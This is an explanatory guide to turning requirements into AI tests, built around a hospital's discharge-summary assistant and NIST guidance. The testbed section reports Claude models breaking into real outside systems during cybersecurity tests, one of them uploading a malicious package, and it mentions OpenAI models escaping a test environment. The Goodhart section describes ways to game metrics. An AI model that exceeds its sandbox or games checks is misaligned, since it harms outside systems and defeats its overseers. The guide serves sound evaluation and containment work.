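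When a tool for predicting reoffending cannot meet every standard of equality at once, somebody has to decide which matters most. That depends partly on what happens to people rated high risk. If they stay in jail, a false alarm seriously harms someone who would not have reoffended, which is a good reason to require equal false-positive rates. If they get extra help, people wrongly rated low risk lose out, so equal miss rates may matter more. A judge who reads the scores needs them to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is a reason to require calibration. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A statistician can show the consequences of each choice, but a court or legislature has to choose, and the requirement should record its decision. For example, the requirement might be that, among people who do not reoffend, the shares rated high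 risk in the two groups differ by no more than two percentage points.

### How many drafts to check

For patients who have an allergy, the hospital measures the share of drafts that omit one, and the pass mark is fewer than 1 in 1,000. To judge whether that is strict enough, the hospital could check how often its doctors omit an allergy when they write summaries without help. If they do so in 1 of every 200 summaries, the assistant must omit allergies less than one-fifth as often to pass. NIST's *Measure*, part of a guide to version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that organisations define acceptable performance limits and record which metrics they considered but did not use.

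The hospital also has to decide how sure it wants to be. An assistant that omits an allergy in exactly 1 of every 1,000 drafts does not meet the requirement, so the test should rarely let it through. "95% confidence" means that such an assistant has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the hospital allows no failures in the test, the calculation is short:

1. The chance that this assistant gets one draft right is 0.999.
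2. If the drafts are independent, its chance of getting *n* drafts right is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.999ⁿ.
3. The hospital needs 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is about 2,994.2.
4. The pharmacists therefore have to check 2,995 drafts and find no omissions.

If *n* tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

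Many AI safety tests are too small for a pass mark this strict. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model giving a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. AdvBench is large enough to test for more frequent failures, since ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes only 299 prompts.

The chance that an assistant that passed meets the requirement depends partly on how good it was likely to be before the test. People often overlook this and read 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the assistant meets the requirement. An assistant that fails 1 time in 2,000 is only about 4.5 times as likely to get through 2,995 drafts without a failure as one that fails 1 time in 1,000. A hospital with strong reasons to suspect the worse rate should therefore still have doubts after a test with no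 failures. Kaur shows how to set the standard of evidence from how harmful a mistake would be. Someone who initially thinks the two rates equally likely, and considers a bad release 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, would need 9,204 trials without a failure.

The test also fails most assistants that are twice as good as required. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 passes only 22% of the time, because its chance of producing 2,995 drafts without a failure is 0.9995^2,995, or about 0.22. The hospital can pass good assistants more often by allowing some failures, but it then has to check more drafts to keep the same protection against bad ones.

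| Drafts to check | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| About 4,740 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| About 19,400 | 12 | 5% | 82% | Over 99% |

The hospital has to pick a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans to check 2,995 drafts, finds one omission, and only then decides to extend the test to 4,740 drafts and allow one omission. The assistant that fails 1 time in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

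Even the smallest test, with 2,995 suitable drafts, would take each of the two pharmacists about 250 hours at five minutes a draft. If the wards send home 1,000 adults a month and one in five has an allergy, those drafts would take 15 months to arrive, and the supplier would probably have updated the assistant by then. The hospital would do better to run the assistant on stored records.

The hospital could also reduce the share of cases that it has to test by sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove that a program works on all but a small share of its inputs, the number of runs needed falls in proportion to that share. Similarly, the hospital could use ordinary software to copy the allergy field into every draft. Suppose this covers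 nine in ten patients with allergies, and the rest have allergies that appear only in the notes. The assistant can then fail on up to 1 in 100 of those harder cases and stay within 1 in 1,000 overall, so 299 drafts from that group without a failure would be enough. But the saving disappears if the copying ever fails, for example because a later step cuts the draft to 500 words.

The pharmacists will make mistakes too. If they spot only four in five omissions, the hospital needs 3,744 clean drafts instead of 2,995. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders, which rise with the stakes. On a scale that corrects for chance as kappa does, the minimums are 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 when the result decides whether a system goes into use. The hospital would need more evidence than agreement, since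 two pharmacists can overlook the same allergy.

### When trials are not independent

The hospital can multiply 0.999 by itself only if the result for one draft gives no information about the others. Suppose that every omission comes from the notes of 1 nurse in 100, whose private abbreviations cause the assistant to drop an allergy in 1 of every 10 drafts. The overall rate is 1 in 1,000, so the assistant should fail the test. To save time, the pharmacists pick 30 nurses at random and check 100 drafts based on each nurse's notes, for a total of 3,000, slightly more than the calculation requires. Nearly three in four such samples will include none of the nurses who use these abbreviations, and the assistant will pass, so the chance of catching the problem is far below 95%.

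Picking individual drafts at random from all the nurses' patients would fix this, but it wouldn't account for changes after the test, such as a software update or a new group of nurses.

Benchmark questions are often clustered too, because their makers write many from one template or about one passage. A standard correction is to divide the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of trials in a cluster and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a cluster are. With clusters of 10 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 2,995 drafts carry about as much information as 1,576 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and prefers to model the clusters directly.

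Confidence intervals can be much too narrow when related responses are treated as independent. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how far Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, collected 8,830 responses from 350 prompts. These carried about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, so the stated confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings held in a reanalysis that accounted for this clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the correct margin of error on a reading test with many questions per passage was about three times the margin calculated as if the questions were independent.

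The hospital would not solve the problem by asking the same language model to grade each draft repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, ten judgements of the same item by the same model provided as much information as between one and two independent judgements, because a model that misreads an item once, such as an allergy, will usually misread it again.

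### Reporting uncertainty

A score on a limited number of trials is an estimate, but few benchmark papers report its uncertainty. The usual measure is the standard error, which for a share *s* of *n* independent trials is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*. If an assistant gets 180 of 200 drafts right, its score is 90% and the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 86% to 94%. Another assistant that scores 92% on 200 different drafts may be no better.

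The formula is unreliable for very rare failures. If the hospital finds no omissions in 2,995 drafts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the omission rate is certain to be zero. An exact method puts the upper limit on that rate at 1 in 1,000, and the hospital should report this limit along with the number of drafts.

An interval also needs a statement of what it covers. NIST's guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform on next year's patients needs generalised accuracy, which is more uncertain because a different selection of questions could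 have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

The simple formula suits generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance. Keller and colleagues also tried a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's capability together. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, it produced narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. It requires more assumptions about the data, though an evaluator can check some of them.

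Such a model can also show what kind of failure produced an average score. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On one set, the models answered the same question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the other, their answers to the same question varied more. If the assistant always fails on the same few records, the hospital can look for what those records have in common. If it fails occasionally on any record, generating a second draft and comparing the two might catch the mistake.

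Comparing two systems usually takes more data than checking one against a pass mark. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. Miller recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Because the same questions tend to be hard for both systems, this removes some of the noise without requiring more questions. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates the sample size, allows for clusters and corrects for multiple comparisons.

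NIST's other statistical guidance of 2026 is less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January with a section on analysing and reporting results, and asked for comments until the end of March.

### Trade-offs and combined scores

Improving a system on one metric often makes it worse on another. The assistant could name only the allergies it finds clear evidence for, or every allergy that the notes hint at. The second approach omits fewer but invents more, and a false penicillin allergy can deprive a patient of the best drug. (Chatbots that refuse more harmful requests can similarly refuse more harmless ones.) Say that the supplier offers three settings, with these invented results for every 10,000 drafts:

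| Setting | Drafts with an omitted allergy | Drafts with a false allergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Middle | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Eager | 3 | 200 | 203 |

The cautious setting has the best total, but it omits an allergy in 2 of every 1,000 drafts and so fails the requirement. The total also gives omitted and false allergies equal weight, which nobody at the hospital had decided to do. It is better to apply the pass mark for omissions first, which leaves the middle and eager settings, and then choose the one with fewer false allergies.

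Combining whole characteristics into one trustworthiness score makes the same problem worse, because the parts have less in common. Suppose one assistant scores 0.98 for reliability and 0.60 for privacy, and another scores 0.85 and 0.80. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.825 to 0.79. If reliability counts double, the first wins by 0.85 to 0.83. The result depends on who sets the weights, and a buyer who sees only the final score can't tell that someone chose them. The scale also matters. If the reliability scores are shares of good drafts, the second assistant fails more than seven times as often as the first, yet the gap between their reliability scores is smaller than the gap between their privacy scores.

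In ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of AI systems, NIST combined many indicators into an index called CoRIx. It reported that it still intended to explore how to weight the indicators and was still developing ways to carry each one's uncertainty through to the final score.

Averages within one characteristic can hide just as much. If all the omissions fall on the 5% of patients who need an interpreter, an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1 in 50 for them. NIST recommends looking beyond averages for pockets of serious failure. Getting the same assurance for every group takes much more testing, because the hospital needs 2,995 clean drafts from each one.

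Separate pass marks for each characteristic avoid the weighting problem but reject more good systems. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. The hospital can keep strict pass marks for the most serious harms and report the other results without pass marks. It can still reasonably use a combined score to shorten a list of products that have all passed, as long as it publishes the weights and the separate scores.

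### When a metric becomes a target

A useful metric can stop being useful once people have a financial reason to improve it. This is Goodhart's law. For example, a supplier that has to keep omissions below 1 in 1,000 could add a line to every draft saying that the patient may be allergic to penicillin, aspirin and latex. Omissions would fall, but patients would be worse off. The hospital can prevent this by setting a pass mark for false allergies, but only if it anticipates the trick.

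A target can do damage even when nobody cheats. The supplier's engineers may spend all their time on allergies because the contract sets a target for them, while missing follow-up appointments become more common. NIST advises organisations to document any risks they decide not to measure, so the hospital can at least see where to look for neglect.

Metrics that take little effort to apply are especially easy to satisfy without meeting the requirement. The hospital might save 500 hours of pharmacists' time by having software check whether the name of each allergy appears in the draft. "No known allergy to penicillin" would then count as a success for a patient who is allergic to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score, and recommends checking automatic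 scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data and raise its score, as probably happened with GSM8K. In July 2026 NIST announced AITE, a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

Even if the test data were hidden, a supplier could keep resubmitting an assistant until it passed. An assistant that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the hospital's test, but if the supplier can submit it ten times, with new records each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 40%. The hospital should limit the number of attempts, or require more clean drafts after each failed attempt, and publish every result.

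## Building benchmarks and testbeds from requirements

The hospital now has a requirement, a metric and a pass mark, but nothing to test the assistant on. For the allergy requirement, it needs a set of patient records, an answer key that lists the allergies in each record, and a rule for comparing drafts with the key. Some of its other requirements need a different kind of test.

### When a fixed benchmark is enough

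A fixed benchmark is enough when testers can tell from the system's output whether it met the requirement, and when nothing in the situation reacts to what the system does. According to ExecutiveGov's report on NIST's draft guidance, automated benchmarks suit structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers better than subjective or changing tasks. The allergy requirement fits this description because a stored record stays the same whatever the assistant writes about it.

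| What the hospital wants to know | What the answer depends on | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the draft name every recorded allergy? | The draft and the record | Fixed benchmark of stored records |
| Can the night manager stop all drafting within five minutes? | The software, the alarms and the manager's access rights | Testbed with a copy of the hospital's computer system |
| Do ward doctors notice when an allergy is missing? | The doctors' attention | Study with human users |
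| Do staff use the assistant for things nobody planned? | Daily life on the wards | Field trial |

The tests lower in the table generally cost more and can put real people at risk, so it makes sense to start at the top. An assistant that fails on stored records does not need to be tested on a ward. Jane Pinelis of the US Department of Defense described a similar progression in 2021, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*. The department tests an algorithm on reserved data, then as part of a larger system, then with the people who will operate it, and finally in operational conditions.

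A study with users needs a comparison. The hospital could randomly assign some doctors to correct the assistant's drafts and others to write summaries unaided, all for fictional patients, and plant a few omissions in the drafts. If the doctors with drafts leave out more allergies, the assistant has made the summaries worse, even if its drafts are good on average. Evaluators often call this kind of experiment an uplift study, because it measures how much AI adds to what people can do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows its method from fields with a long record of such trials, including medicine, economics and psychology. It adds a principle on transparency and repeatability to four established kinds of validity. Repeating an AI trial can be difficult because the supplier may replace the tested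 version before the trial ends.

### Defining the space and sampling from it

The allergy requirement covers adults leaving the general medical wards with at least one recorded allergy. Before choosing records, the hospital lists the differences between these patients that could plausibly affect the result: where staff recorded the allergy, how common the allergy is, how long the record is, and whether the record contradicts itself. Even if each has only two values, there are 16 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. The hospital decides the first two differences matter most.

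A simple random sample would provide little information about the hardest cases. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients with an allergy has a rare one, such as an allergy to a skin disinfectant, that appears only in the notes. A random sample of 3,000 drafts would include about 30 patients with a rare allergy. If the assistant omitted 4% of these rare allergies, there would be a 29% chance that the sample contained no such omission.

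The hospital therefore picks extra records from the small groups on purpose. This makes the sample unrepresentative, so it has to weight each group's failure rate by that group's share of real patients. With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Where the allergy appears | Share of patients with an allergy | Drafts checked | Omissions | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
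| In the allergy field | 90% | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Only in the notes, common allergy | 9% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.018% |
| Only in the notes, rare allergy | 1% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 0.040% |
| All | 100% | 3,000 | 22 | | 0.058% |

The weighted omission rate is about 0.6 in 1,000, which is below the pass mark. Dividing 22 omissions by 3,000 drafts gives 7.3 in 1,000, more than seven times the pass mark, but this unweighted rate is wrong for this purpose because one-sixth of the sample comes from a group that makes up one-hundredth of the patients.

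But the hospital can't yet say that the assistant has passed. By the rule of three, even with no failures in 1,500 drafts, the failure rate in the largest group could still be as high as 2 in 1,000. Because that group makes up 90% of patients, this alone could make the assistant fail. The hospital sampled rare cases heavily, so it has too little evidence about ordinary ones, but these are easy to test. If conventional software copies the allergy field into a fixed line of every draft, a second program can check that line in tens of thousands of stored cases, and the pharmacists can spend their time on the notes.

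The weights are estimates too. If rare allergies found only in the notes affect 3% of these patients instead of 1%, that group alone would contribute 1.2 omissions in 1,000, and the assistant would fail. The hospital should estimate the shares from a random sample of records that pharmacists read in full, not from a keyword search. A search for "allergy" will miss the abbreviations and misspellings that the assistant is also likely to miss, so the hardest cases would be left out of both the sample and the weights.

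If there are fewer than 500 suitable records, pharmacists can add a rare allergy to copies of real notes, worded as a nurse would write it. The hospital should report results on these copies separately, because people who invent test cases tend to write more clearly than staff at the end of a night shift.

### Writing the scoring rule

"Names every allergy" sounds clear until two pharmacists mark the same draft. The hospital has to settle the borderline cases before the test:

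- A brand name counts if the record uses the generic name, and the reverse.
- "Allergic to an antibiotic" doesn't count when the record says penicillin.
- "No known allergy to penicillin" is an omission if the patient has one.
- A record for which the assistant produces no draft goes into a separate count, which the hospital publishes beside the omission rate.

Without the last rule, an assistant could achieve a very low omission rate by declining every long, messy record, because only the records it accepted would count.

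Next the hospital chooses who or what applies the rule. Exact matching, in which software looks for a specific string, is fast and consistent. It works for the copied line, which always has the same form, but not for free text. Pharmacists can grade free text, but slowly. A language model can also do it at much lower cost, but it may share the assistant's weaknesses. If both models misread the same abbreviation, the grader will miss the omission.

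The hospital should test a grader by deleting allergies from a few hundred good drafts and counting how many deletions it catches. Some deletions should be difficult to spot, such as a draft that keeps two of a patient's three allergies. General agreement with pharmacists isn't enough on its own, because omissions are so rare that a grader that approved every draft would nearly always be right, like the skin cancer app that always answered "no melanoma". For the same reason, the representative sample that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for checking automatic scores would contain hardly any omissions to test the grader on.

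Answer keys also contain mistakes, which distort some measurements more than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, on a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench. The researchers measured whether an agent's confidence in its work matched its success. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that had confidently done the right thing looked overconfident. After the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, scores on this measure improved for almost every agent. They think such errors distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

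For the discharge summaries, two pharmacists should build the key by reading each record before they see any draft. If they read the draft first, they will tend to look for the allergies it mentions and overlook the ones it leaves out.

### Keeping items secret and records complete

Test items lose much of their value once a developer has seen them, so evaluators withhold the test part of their data. NIST did this for FERET, an early face recognition evaluation that Jonathon Phillips of NIST described at the 2021 workshop.

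Test records are harder to keep secret when a supplier runs the model on its own computers, because testing sends the supplier those records. The hospital could require the supplier by contract to delete the records and not train on them, or insist on running the assistant on the hospital's own machines. The hospital will also want to show the supplier some failures so that engineers can fix them. It should then remove any record it has shown from the test set and replace it with a new one from the same group.

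The hospital should write down how it drew the sample, which records it excluded and why, the weights, the scoring rule, the version of the assistant, and every disagreement between the pharmacists. If it adjusts the test, the international network advises logging each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. Otherwise nobody can tell a fair correction from a change that happened to help the supplier. Full transcripts are also worth keeping. The Princeton researchers learned from theirs that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown.

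### The Text Retrieval Conference

Testers were turning users' needs into test items long before language models. NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, began in 1992 to compare systems that search large collections of text. Each test collection consists of documents, queries, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each query.

"Relevant" is as vague as "reliable", and NIST defined it in terms of a user's task. Assessors imagined writing a report on the query's subject, and counted a document as relevant if they would use any of its information in the report. This definition suited analysts who wanted everything on a subject, but it would have been a poor one for someone who wanted a single quick answer, because ten documents repeating the same fact would all count as relevant.

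The first collection had roughly 740,000 documents and 50 queries, or 37 million possible pairs. One person judging a pair every 30 seconds would have needed about 150 years of full-time work. TREC solved the problem with a method called pooling:

1. Each team runs its search system and submits a ranked list of documents for every query.
2. NIST takes the top documents from many teams' lists, often the first 100, and merges them into one pool for each query.
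3. An assessor reads every document in the pool and judges whether it is relevant.
4. Scoring treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

The fourth step relies on the assumption that documents no system ranked highly are seldom relevant. This can unfairly penalize a new kind of system that finds relevant documents the older ones missed. The hospital could build its answer key in a similar way, by pooling the allergies that pharmacists, a keyword search and several different models find in each record, then having a pharmacist rule on each. The key would omit any allergy that none of them found, so a new model that found one could be wrongly marked down.

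Ellen Voorhees of NIST later compared different assessors' judgements on the same queries. Two assessors' sets of relevant documents typically overlapped by less than half, yet the ranking of the search systems hardly changed. The judgements were therefore good enough for TREC's participants, who needed to know which system was better, but much less reliable for showing that a system finds 80% of relevant documents. A hospital that has to compare an omission rate with a pass mark needs an accurate absolute number, so it needs a better answer key than TREC did.

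NIST still started with needs when it extended TREC to video. Its slides on detecting events in surveillance footage list "Determine Program Requirements" as the first step in the evaluation process, before the evaluation plan, the task definitions and the metrics. A test built from requirements can still be far simpler than the real task. One panellist at the 2021 workshop recalled having to reduce a task to a very simple form before anyone could make progress, with the complications to be added back later.

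### Test methods for emergency-response robots

Robots that search collapsed buildings are a clearer case, because their users could state their needs in physical terms. In 2005, with support from the Department of Homeland Security, NIST began asking members of urban search-and-rescue teams what they wanted robots to do. The responders produced more than 100 requirements, including climbing stairs, crossing rubble, seeing detail through a camera and staying in radio contact.

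NIST's engineers then built a separate apparatus for each ability. To test a robot's camera, they had the operator read an eye chart through it. To simulate rubble, they used fields of wooden posts cut to set lengths. Any laboratory can build these fields cheaply, and they give every robot the same uneven surface. The operator usually sits where they can't see or hear the robot, because a responder outside a collapsed building couldn't either.

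The wooden posts stand in for rubble, as a steel anvil stands in for a road. To check whether the substitutes were good ones, NIST took robots to responders' training sites and had the responders use them in mock disasters. Some needs turned out to require new tests or changes to old ones, so the requirements and the apparatus developed together. ASTM International then published many of the methods as standard tests that other laboratories could repeat.

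These standards mostly specify how to measure performance and leave the pass mark to the buyer. A bomb squad and a mine rescue team can use the same staircase test but require different results. This approach would be harder to apply to fairness, where much of the disagreement is about what to measure.

### Current guidance and NIST's hidden tests

Many AI evaluations do not follow the order that NIST used with robots. In a post on measurement science, NIST wrote that many evaluations of AI systems "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". In 2026, NIST and its foreign counterparts published several documents that could help, though the documents differ in how much an evaluator must decide in advance.

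The most direct guidance is the international network's July document, written for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that they specify the purpose of the evaluation before they develop or run a test, and refer to it in their report. They should first decide why they are testing, then define the capability they want to measure, and then consider whether the test measures it. The reason for testing affects even small choices. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model could do may adjust the instructions to suit that model. The hospital should instead run the assistant exactly as the wards will, because its requirement concerns ordinary use. The network's guidance does not cover agents, uplift studies or how to build a new benchmark.

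In NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, the first practice is likewise to define the objectives, and the second is to select benchmarks that meet them. In July the network was still linking to this draft, which NIST released in January.

An evaluator can follow both practices and still choose the wrong objective. The draft focuses on capability, or what a model can do, and the Princeton researchers wanted NIST to list reliability alongside it. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. A single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Those models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the argument for repeated runs doesn't depend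 on its size.

A third document, NIST's August 2026 draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, is meant for organisations that have to design their own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Corporate Compliance Insights lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. The organisation states its objectives in the first stage and only later decides what to measure. Of the 2026 documents, this one comes closest to setting requirements before tests, and it would suit the hospital best.

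In November, NIST announced a draft about uplift studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. Whatever the final text requires, researchers need some objective to design an uplift study, because they must choose a task, a group of people and a comparison before they recruit anyone. Comparing AI with an internet search measures something different from comparing it with no help at all.

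An objective is less specific than a requirement. "Assess the risk that criminals will misuse this model for hacking" is a good objective, but it does not specify the conditions, the measure or the pass mark.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), with its hidden test data, works from the other direction, starting from a task that someone brings. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, an outside organisation supplies a dataset and "a meaningful task" to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST calls AITE a testbed, but each of its tests is really a benchmark in a locked room, with fixed items and a metric. The first three are:

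| Task | Items | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in video | 3,000 | Detection cost |

AITE asks for a task before testing begins, and NIST publishes a specification for each test, but the task may not reflect a well-examined need. NIST (2026) explains in its road map that, in the early phases, it will choose datasets partly by how easily it can add them. AITE launched with results from a single model.

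The video test shows how much a scoring rule can decide. A model sees three frames from a scripted video and answers yes or no to whether they show a public safety event. NIST (2026) assumes that 1% of real cases are events and gives a false alarm 20 times the cost of a miss. After rescaling, the score is

*score* = *miss rate* + *β* × *false-alarm rate*, where *β* = (20 / 1) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1,980,

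and lower is better. A model that always answers "no" misses everything, raises no false alarms and scores 1. A model that catches every event but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 uneventful cases scores 1.98, so it ranks below the model that is no use at all.

This is an odd result for a test whose introduction warns of lives lost when responders act too late. A false alarm takes up some of a dispatcher's time looking at pictures. NIST may have had a good reason for the weights, such as dispatchers who stop looking after too many false alarms, but the specification doesn't give one. Or the two weights may have been swapped by mistake. If a miss had 20 times the weight of a false alarm, *β* would be 4.95 and the second model would score about 0.005, which is excellent. Because NIST published the weights, a fire chief can spot the problem and object before anyone buys a system based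 on the ranking.

NIST rightly cautions in its *FAQs* that a test needs data like those of the actual application, and that nobody should expect similar scores on new data and tasks.

### The testbed's own requirements

A test can cause harm if its environment is faulty. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, as Anthropic recounts in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

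The testers told the models that everything was simulated. This was an assumption about the environment, and somebody should have tested it like any other. It also gave the models a reason to discount signs that their surroundings were real, so the testers couldn't rely on a model to notice the fault and stop. Testers who need isolation have to enforce it through the network, because instructions can't enforce it.

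The errors also invalidated the measurement, because the test was meant to show how a model attacks simulated targets, not real ones.

Other industries routinely check their testing equipment. At the 2021 workshop, Chuck Howell of the research organisation MITRE gave the example of aviation, where the tools used to develop and test a plane's electronics must themselves be shown to be fit for purpose. Howell thought that many tools for examining AI would fail the same scrutiny.

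The hospital's testbed, a copy of its computer system, needs requirements written in the same form as the assistant's. A mistake in the testbed could send an invented discharge summary to a real family doctor.

| Harm | Requirement for the testbed | Check before each test |
|---|---|---|
| A trial draft reaches a real doctor or patient | Nothing inside can send a message to any address outside | An engineer tries every known route out, from inside |
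| A trial changes a real patient's record | The testbed holds only copies and has no password for the live system | The engineer tries to edit a dummy patient in the live system |
| A fault continues unnoticed overnight | A person can halt everything within one minute, from outside the testbed | The person on duty halts a practice run |
| One trial affects the next | Every trial starts from the same saved state | Software compares the state with the saved copy |

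The engineer should repeat these checks after any change to the network, because the change may have broken the testbed's isolation. Ideally, someone who didn't build the testbed would also try to get out of it.

Different tests need different kinds of isolation. AITE mainly aims to keep test data from developers, but a cybersecurity test must also keep the model from reaching systems outside the test environment. PYMNTS noted that AITE's launch followed reports of OpenAI models escaping a test environment, but keeping a dataset secret would not by itself have contained them.

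Isolating a testbed makes it less realistic. The hospital's testbed is cut off from the laboratory's live computers, so it can't show what happens when a biopsy result arrives halfway through a draft unless engineers write a program that imitates the laboratory. That program will leave out problems such as duplicate results and outages unless someone thinks to add them. To find the failures nobody thought to add, the hospital still needs a field trial, starting on one ward, with a doctor checking every draft against the full record.

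## Checking that a benchmark measures what it names

The hospital built its own test, so it knows what its score means. Most people who rely on a benchmark score did not help build the benchmark. They see a number and a label, such as "bias" or "reasoning", and have to work out whether the number is good evidence about what the label names.

### Four checks

Construct validity is too broad to check all at once, so psychologists break it into narrower questions. Four of them are useful for interpreting a benchmark score.

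| Check | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the test items cover the whole concept, or only the parts that are easy to score? | The definition and the items |
| Convergent validity | Do systems that do well on this test also do well on other tests of the same concept? | The same systems' scores on several tests of the concept |
| Discriminant validity | Does the test agree less with tests of other concepts? | The same systems' scores on tests of other concepts |
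| Predictive validity | Do systems with better scores do better in real use? | Records of what happened once people used the systems |

People can check a benchmark's content validity before running a system on it. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself, so good scores on the whole collection would be no evidence about those dangers.

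Running a dummy system can reveal faults that are hard to see by reading the test items. On one set of airline booking tasks that Caban mentions, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

Predictive validity matters most to a buyer, but the evidence for it comes late, so testers often use simulated users first. Caban describes an experiment that compared real people in four countries with language models playing customers, on shopping tasks from τ-bench. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers also underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. A buyer choosing between two agents whose scores differ by a few points could easily pick the wrong one.

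Researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity straight away because both need only test scores, but either check shows little on its own. In a primary school, children with larger shoe sizes tend to do better on reading tests because they are older. Someone who checked only convergent validity might see this agreement and conclude that shoe size measures reading. Checking discriminant validity would reveal the mistake, because shoe size agrees just as well with arithmetic scores.

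### Comparing 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these two checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. Benchmark makers describe their aims in different ways, so the researchers gave similar benchmarks a shared label. For example, they labeled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as "safety detection".

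They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on one benchmark, and the same models finish second, first, third, fifth and fourth on another. If *d* is the difference between a model's two places, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

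A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that one order does little to predict the other. The method ignores how far apart the scores are, which helps when benchmarks use different scales.

Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks and analysed the other 48. On four of the eight, the best model barely beat the median one, so the rankings meant little. The remaining four had problems with answer formats. For bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the researchers' own instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. Anyone who saw only the total scores could have mistaken these errors for poor reasoning.

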